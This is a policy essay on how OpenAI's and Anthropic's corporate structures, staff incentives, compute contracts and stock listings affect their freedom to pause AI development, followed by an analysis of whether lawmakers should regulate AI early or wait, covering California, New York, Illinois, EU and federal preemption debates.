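The new structure capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have been worth $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. An investor near the cap would have had little to gain from faster growth, but one far below it would want growth as much as any other shareholder.

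Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which could in principle have stopped the enterprise. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

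The dispute is weak evidence of how employees would react to a safety pause, because it was not openly about whether to slow AI development. But it does show that legal control gave the directors little power over a united staff when another employer was ready to hire them. If the directors had held out, much of the team would probably have continued its work at Microsoft, so the directors could have ruined OpenAI without reducing the number of competitors in the AI race.

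In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but kept it after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the board. Investors received ordinary shares, so their gains from faster growth are no longer capped.

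Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that a jury unanimously rejected his claims in May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation, and that the judge accepted the verdict. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Musk said he would appeal. The longer of the two time limits was three years and he sued in 2024, so in the jury's view he knew or could have known enough to sue by 2021. OpenAI was far smaller then, and outsiders would have struggled to tell how far the change would go. A court can therefore reverse a restructuring only if someone objects early, when the harm is still hard to prove.

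### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders gave their company more protection against investors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation whose purpose is responsible AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

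The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders have no say and must trust the founders to do the right thing. That is a fair complaint from an investor, but their lack of control has an advantage for someone worried about an AI race, because shareholders who want faster growth can't vote out directors who slow down.

The trust may be weaker than its four seats suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees receive a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters. If he is right, Anthropic's rules give its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. That protects the company from a reckless board, but a trust that wanted to stop development would also need the consent of people whose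 wealth depends on continuing. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

### Contracts, revenue and shares

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its filing, which it said gave it "the option to go public." It went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion including employees' options. OpenAI had not yet listed in May, when The Free Press Journal reported that people expected its listing to be one of the largest in technology.

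Anthropic's contracts limit its freedom more than its shareholders' votes do. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

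Yet Anthropic could afford to stop training for a long time. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale brought in about $105 billion more. Together these would cover payments of $69.8 billion a year for about 3.4 years without any revenue, ignoring salaries. Revenue would also continue during a pause, because customers would keep paying for existing models. But Anthropic can no longer easily stay its present size, because the remaining $658 billion or so has to come from customers or new investors, and both will want better models if competitors have them.

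Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, Grok developer SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion over a six-month pause. Anthropic could use the chips for safety research or for customers during the pause, but if it slowed down alone, it would still be paying a competitor that could spend the money on training its own models.

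Revenue also puts pressure on Anthropic, because people expect so much growth that the company can disappoint them without slowing down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Revenue still grew by close to 50 percent in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mowshowitz nevertheless called this "not good growth" because Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI.

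Employees also have a personal stake. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that they could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must keep most of theirs for up to 180 days. When Anthropic paused later that month, employees could not yet sell most of their holdings, so a fall in the share price could have cost them money. A longer pause might be hard to sustain, because staff who disagreed could join a competitor that was still training.

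| Step | What it bought | What it made harder | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes capped investment (2019) | Money for computing | Staying a research nonprofit | Only by repaying investors or with their consent |
| OpenAI issues uncapped shares (2025) | Much larger investments | Reserving the largest gains for the nonprofit | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic signs long computing contracts | Chips for several years | Staying small | Partly, by renegotiating or reselling capacity |
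| Both companies pay staff partly in shares | Talented people | Stopping against the staff's wishes | For new staff only |
| Anthropic lists its shares (2026) | $79 billion for the company | Ignoring the share price | In theory, by buying out the public |

### Choices closed to everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder for themselves to stop or stay small. They may also have closed off the option of having fewer developers in the AI race for everyone, including people who never worked for them or invested in them.

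A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each of *n* teams is equally likely to build very advanced AI at any time in a window of *T* months, independently of the others. The expected lead of the first team over the second is then

*T* / (*n* + 1) months,

and the first team finishes, on average, the same number of months after the window opens. In a five-year window, two teams give an expected lead of 20 months and three give 15. A third team therefore brings the technology forward by five months and takes five months from the lead that the winner could have spent on testing.

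In practice, the teams are not independent. A new company may take staff and chips from an older one, which slows the older one down. Anthropic's founders had led important work at OpenAI and might have continued to do so. But success also attracts imitators and investors. Two of OpenAI's founders later started competitors, Musk with xAI in 2023 and Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and former employees started Anthropic. OpenAI's founding in 2015 may eventually have added four companies to the race, including OpenAI itself.

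Closing OpenAI or Anthropic now would not reverse the effect of founding it. Its researchers would find other jobs, its customers would switch, and other developers would still know that its methods worked. A developer that shuts down certainly loses its influence and may slow the others very little.

### Whether founding bought an option

The defense of both foundings is that they created options outsiders could not have had. Researchers at a frontier company can study the most capable models before anyone else. Its leaders can set an example in safety policy, and governments listen to them. When they call for a slowdown, critics can't easily dismiss them as people who don't understand the technology or have nothing to lose from one.

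The price of the options is the time that the new company takes away by speeding up the race. Suppose a founding brings dangerous AI forward by *m* months and has a chance *q* of leading to a slowdown of *s* months that would not have happened otherwise. If a month late in development is worth *k* early months, because researchers have more capable models to study, the founding gains time overall when

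*q* × *s* × *k* > *m*.

If the founding loses 12 months and the slowdown would last 24, the chance of a slowdown has to be above 50 percent for the founding to be worthwhile when all months are equally valuable. If a late month is worth three early ones (*k* = 3), 17 percent is enough. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little implies a high *k*. The value of *k* is therefore one of the main cruxes of the dispute, along with how much each company sped up AI development.

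Several events of 2026 support the defense of founding these companies. Amodei could offer to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic because he ran a frontier company, and OpenAI matched his offer. METR could measure the acceleration of AI research partly because Anthropic gave it data on unreleased models. A separate safety institute could only have called on companies to take these measures.

Other evidence counts against it. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic itself, so when the company warns about a fast takeoff, it is warning about a process it is helping to drive. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and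 safeguard them. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI."

Anthropic also cited competition when it weakened its safety policy in February. Both OpenAI and Anthropic made that competition fiercer. Each can truthfully say that it can't slow down alone because of the other, as one would expect if their foundings had sped up the race.

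Public statements are poor evidence for either side. A company that wanted to use its option would call for an industry-wide slowdown, but so might one that only wanted a good reputation, because it would have to give up little unless the others agreed. A unilateral pause is better evidence. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. The November pause followed without any agreement from competitors.

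But Anthropic delayed its next training run by only six weeks. Even if every other developer had done the same, and each late month were worth three early ones, the delay would offset only about four months of acceleration. The pauses of 2026 show that the option to pause exists, but they are far too small to show that it justified the acceleration. Showing that would take a much longer slowdown across the industry.

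Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google already owned DeepMind, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google might have built similar systems a year later and kept them mostly to itself, or a start-up with no interest in safety might have taken OpenAI's place. Such a start-up is more plausible after 2020, when the value of scaling was widely known, than in 2015.

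This makes the case for Anthropic stronger than the case for OpenAI. Anthropic joined a race that was already under way, so it probably changed the pace less, and it has provided much of the evidence that outsiders now use to judge that pace. OpenAI achieved its original aim of preventing Google from leading alone. But it did so by starting the kind of race that OpenAI warned in its charter could leave too little time for safety precautions, and that outcome was easier to foresee in 2015 than the benefits were.

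### What could have kept more choices open

The founders could have set up a safety institute that trained no frontier models and negotiated access to other companies' systems. METR and Redwood Research do some of this today. Such an institute would not add a competitor to the race, and it could close without harming anyone's business plan. But in 2015 Google had little reason to open its laboratory to critics, and an institute that depends on access may hesitate to criticize the companies that grant it. If Anthropic was right that some dangers appear only in the largest models, researchers without access would have missed them.

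OpenAI could have let outsiders decide when its promise to stop competing took effect. For example, three independent judges could have reviewed the leading projects each year. This would have made the promise much more credible, but it would also have made raising money harder, because investors would have known that the judges could order the company to help a rival. The judges could also have picked the wrong rival, and OpenAI could not have taken back what it had taught them.

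Anthropic could have stayed slightly behind the best public systems, as it did with the first Claude. Safety researchers would still have had fairly capable models to work on, and the company would have put less pressure on the leading companies. However, it would have earned less, and its warnings about dangers that other companies had already seen would have been less persuasive. Staying behind is also harder to justify in a fast takeoff, when researchers may learn little about the newest model by studying one six months behind the frontier.

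Paying staff more in cash and less in shares would have made it easier to stop later. Young companies seldom have the cash, and in 2015 OpenAI was already competing with Google for researchers. It could have offered fixed bonuses, but people who expected the company's value to rise a thousandfold would have asked for shares anyway.

The computing contracts could have included a right to suspend payments during a safety pause. If SpaceXAI had charged 5 percent more for this right on its $120.5 billion contract, Anthropic would have paid about $6 billion extra and saved $18.6 billion in a six-month pause. The right would have been worth buying if the chance of such a pause was above about 32 percent. That threshold would have been higher if Anthropic could have put the idle chips to other uses. A supplier might have refused, since its own lenders expect steady payments. Founders can negotiate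 such terms at the lowest price before they depend on a supplier, but that is also when they know least about whether they will need to pause.

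## Passing AI laws early or waiting to learn

Like founders negotiating computing contracts, lawmakers can set terms most easily before anyone knows which ones will matter. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but nobody can foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

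Collingridge wanted governments to move in small steps, keep technologies flexible and limit the harm from mistakes, so that people could learn quickly and correct them. He didn't conclude that governments should ban whatever they can't predict. His approach works less well in a fast takeoff, when developers may release several new generations of AI before a legislature has corrected its first mistake.

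### Economic models of irreversible choices

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. A government can build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it should build now only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by a margin, because it can't use what it learns after building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can't recover the cost of a factory should wait until the expected returns cover both the cost and the option value, which is the value of being able to decide later.

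Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Opponents of a law can argue for delaying it because companies never recover what they spend on compliance. Supporters can argue for delaying the technology instead, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The choice between them depends largely on which mistake is harder to undo.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models an economy that can adopt a technology which raises growth but might cause a disaster. The damage would be proportional to the technology's capability, and some industries couldn't switch back afterwards. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

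In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and when it does, half of the industries using the technology can't give it up. By their formula, ten years without a disaster lower the chance to about 13 percent, and twenty lower it to about 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

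In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also makes a disaster worse, while the growth lost to a short delay is small compared with decades of growth. In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each industry would correct this, but a government would need to know a great deal about every industry to set them. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

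Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that wider use reveals harm sooner.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 a year, with a 30 percent chance that it also does 35 in harm every year. A government that expected to learn nothing would reject it, because it would lose 0.5 a year on average. But if one year of full use reveals whether AI does this harm, and the government can then withdraw it, trying AI is worth 6.5 on average over two years. The government loses an average of 0.5 in the first year and has a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second.

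If the government can't withdraw AI, a full release loses 1 over the two years. Starting at half scale gains about 1.1, assuming that use at half scale has an even chance of exposing any harm. A limited trial is then better than either a ban or a full release.

The table shows how Gans expects learning to change AI adoption, relative to what a government would do if it expected to learn nothing. An optimist is a government that would adopt AI even if it expected to learn nothing, and a pessimist is one that would not.

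| How people discover harm | If the government can withdraw AI | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt sooner | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try some |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but schools will discover its effect on pupils only by using it. Gans mostly has familiar harms in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs. His argument for learning by use is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because people might learn of the danger only after a pandemic had begun.

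### When waiting is worthwhile

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some threat from AI is serious. A law would cost 20, and it would avert 100 in harm if the threat is serious and nothing otherwise. Passing the law now is worth

0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10.

A legislature that waits for the truth pays for the law only if it needs one. But it may lose the chance to act, with probability *q*, because the harm has already happened or the votes are gone. Waiting is worth

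0.3 × (100 − 20) × (1 − *q*) = 24(1 − *q*),

so waiting wins if *q* is below about 58 percent.

Now suppose the legislature can repeal an unneeded law early, so that the mistake costs only 5. Passing the law is then worth

0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 5 = 20.5,

and waiting wins only if *q* is below about 15 percent. Easy repeal can even justify a law against an unlikely threat. If the chance of a serious threat is 10 percent, a permanent law loses 10 on average while a repealable one gains 3.5, though waiting is still better if *q* is below about 56 percent.

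But opponents can also repeal a law that the public needs. Suppose they do this with probability *z*, early enough that the law averts nothing and costs 5. The repealable law is then worth 20.5 − 25.5*z*, and a permanent one is better if *z* is above about 41 percent.

Waiting may also fail to reveal the truth. If it has only a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and the legislature passes the permanent law when it doesn't, waiting is better only if *q* is below about 41 percent, down from 58 percent.

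The longer a legislature waits, the larger *q* becomes. If the chance of still being able to act halves every two years, it is worth waiting up to 30 months to learn the truth before passing a permanent law, but only about 5 months before passing a repealable one. If the chance halves every six months, as it might in a fast takeoff, the limits fall to about 8 months for a permanent law and 6 weeks for a repealable one.

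### Policy windows and the laws so far

A legislature can lose its chance to regulate AI for political or technical reasons. The political scientist John Kingdon described "policy windows", short periods when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political support come together. These windows often reopen after an election or an accident, but a legislature that waits until a model's weights are published can no longer keep them from the public.

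| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Nobody, since it never became law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The legislature, with yearly advice on definitions from a state department |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with a delay for high-risk uses | Officials for some parts, lawmakers for the rest |
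| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The legislature, while a state office writes detailed rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The legislature |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A House bill whose Democratic sponsor is rewriting it | Congress, if it passes |

#### California

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to shut those models down.

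Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill regulated large systems even when they performed basic functions. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for this analysis.

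The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped write it and that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for safety protocols, since the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow protocols of their choice.

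The experts published their report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, a year after the veto. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 mainly requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its liability for harm.

By waiting, California gained expert advice and a law that the governor would sign. It probably learned less about whether the threat was serious, since much of the strongest evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, came in 2026. The window reopened within a year, but for a weaker law. In the example, if the later law averts 50 instead of 100 and costs 10 instead of 20, waiting is worth 12(1 − *q*), which is more than the value of passing the stronger, permanent law only if *q* is below about 17 percent.

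This counts against the veto only if SB 1047 would have worked. If its shutdown and liability rules would have prevented little harm, California lost a year but avoided a worse mistake.

#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The negotiations were slow, which happened to give lawmakers time to learn about general-purpose models and add rules for them. The Act would have lacked these rules if it had passed quickly in its original form.

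The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers therefore learned more about how long a law takes to implement than about the dangers of AI.

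If the length of tasks AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay. But separate rules for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the delay matters more for everyday harms than for a fast takeoff.

A delay also keeps more options open than having no law, because the duties will begin in December 2027 unless lawmakers vote again. But companies may expect another postponement and stop preparing, and those that prepared on time have already paid to do so.

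Kolt and colleagues expect the Act to be difficult to amend, though officials can change certain provisions and rely on outside standards and a code of practice. The 2026 amendment shows that lawmakers can change the Act when they agree to. Kolt and colleagues also criticize the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm and so leaves out the unforeseeable harms that make AI hard to regulate.

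#### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the plan to align it largely with California's law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The changes made it easier for companies to operate in both states, but they are weak evidence that New York had learned more about AI.

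The heaviest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes, so the fines alone are unlikely to change its behavior much.

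A company that breaks the promises in its framework can face those penalties. But it can change the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's law would therefore probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, though the state might have punished the company for ignoring the pledge while it was in force.

Illinois' SB 315 resembles the other two state laws but adds independent compliance audits, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Such audits could expose a company that claims to follow its framework but doesn't. Illinois could build on California's SB 53, but that law had been in force for only months, so it was too early to learn from its results.

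### The dispute over federal preemption

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president can't preempt, or override, state laws without Congress.

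Pressure can change state laws even without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's early law was easy to revise, but the law's opponents may have influenced the revision more than evidence did.

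In Utah, an AI safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, so Utah may have another chance to pass it within a year or so.

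In June 2026, US House members from both parties released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). At a December debate, Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of tasks AI can finish kept doubling at its recent rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years.

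Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only weaker state laws, an approach known as floor preemption. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

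The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which may give Trahan's version a chance to pass. But they will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, so they would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

A federal floor would keep more choices open than a ceiling, because states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. It would also let officials see, after a few years, whether New York's 72-hour deadline or Illinois' audits had revealed problems that California's rules missed.

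Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warns that conflicting state laws are expensive, especially for small companies. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. The concern about small companies applies less to the laws discussed here, because their heaviest duties apply only to very large developers. A company can also satisfy two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Conflicting definitions are harder to reconcile, and a federal floor would not necessarily remove them.

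Prolonged uncertainty about the law is also harmful, because companies may hold back for fear of a law that never passes. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

### Evidence that only a law can produce

Newsom's demand for evidence before regulation is reasonable when the evidence will arrive anyway. But companies hold much of the best evidence about advanced AI and can keep it private, as Anthropic did with most of the information METR found most useful. A legislature that waits for companies to volunteer this evidence may learn little.

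In the earlier example, suppose the truth is revealed only if a law forces companies to disclose it. A legislature that waits without one learns nothing, so waiting is worth at most 10(1 − *q*), never more than acting now. A disclosure law that reveals the truth but lowers the payoff by 2 is worth 24(1 − *q*) − 2. If *q* is 20 percent, the disclosure law is worth 17.2, compared with 10 for passing the permanent law immediately and 8 for waiting. A full law that includes disclosure and is easy to repeal would be worth even more, at 20.5.

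Kolt and colleagues also object to making regulators meet a high burden of proof before they act. When harm spreads quickly through connected systems, delay can multiply the damage, while the downsides of acting early often only add up. They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before officials have complete information. For example, regulators could tighten safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

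This argument is strong for AI that runs a power grid and weaker for a chatbot that gives bad advice to one person at a time. Early action can also do harm. A mistaken limit on AI research could delay a medical treatment for millions of people, and the harm grows with every month of delay.

New York's summaries of internal risks may be the most useful evidence the state laws produce, because a fast takeoff could begin with models that no customer has used. Companies send these summaries to a state office, which may also partly address Sam McCandlish's worry that publishing details helps competitors. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then learn from New York's law before passing their own.

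The summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so news from the start of a quarter could be four months old when it arrives. The companies also write the summaries themselves, and officials may lack the expertise to notice what is missing. The state has asked a new research center at Binghamton University to help review companies' safety frameworks, but the center can examine only what it receives.

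Officials must also be able to act on what they learn. If New York's reports show that a company's models have begun to dramatically speed up AI research, the legislature may need months to pass stronger rules. It could instead pass those rules now and have them take effect when independent evaluators confirm an agreed level of acceleration. Legislators could still vote to stop the rules, but supporters would not need a second policy window. The trigger might be badly chosen, and in a fast takeoff the legislature could discover this too late to correct it.
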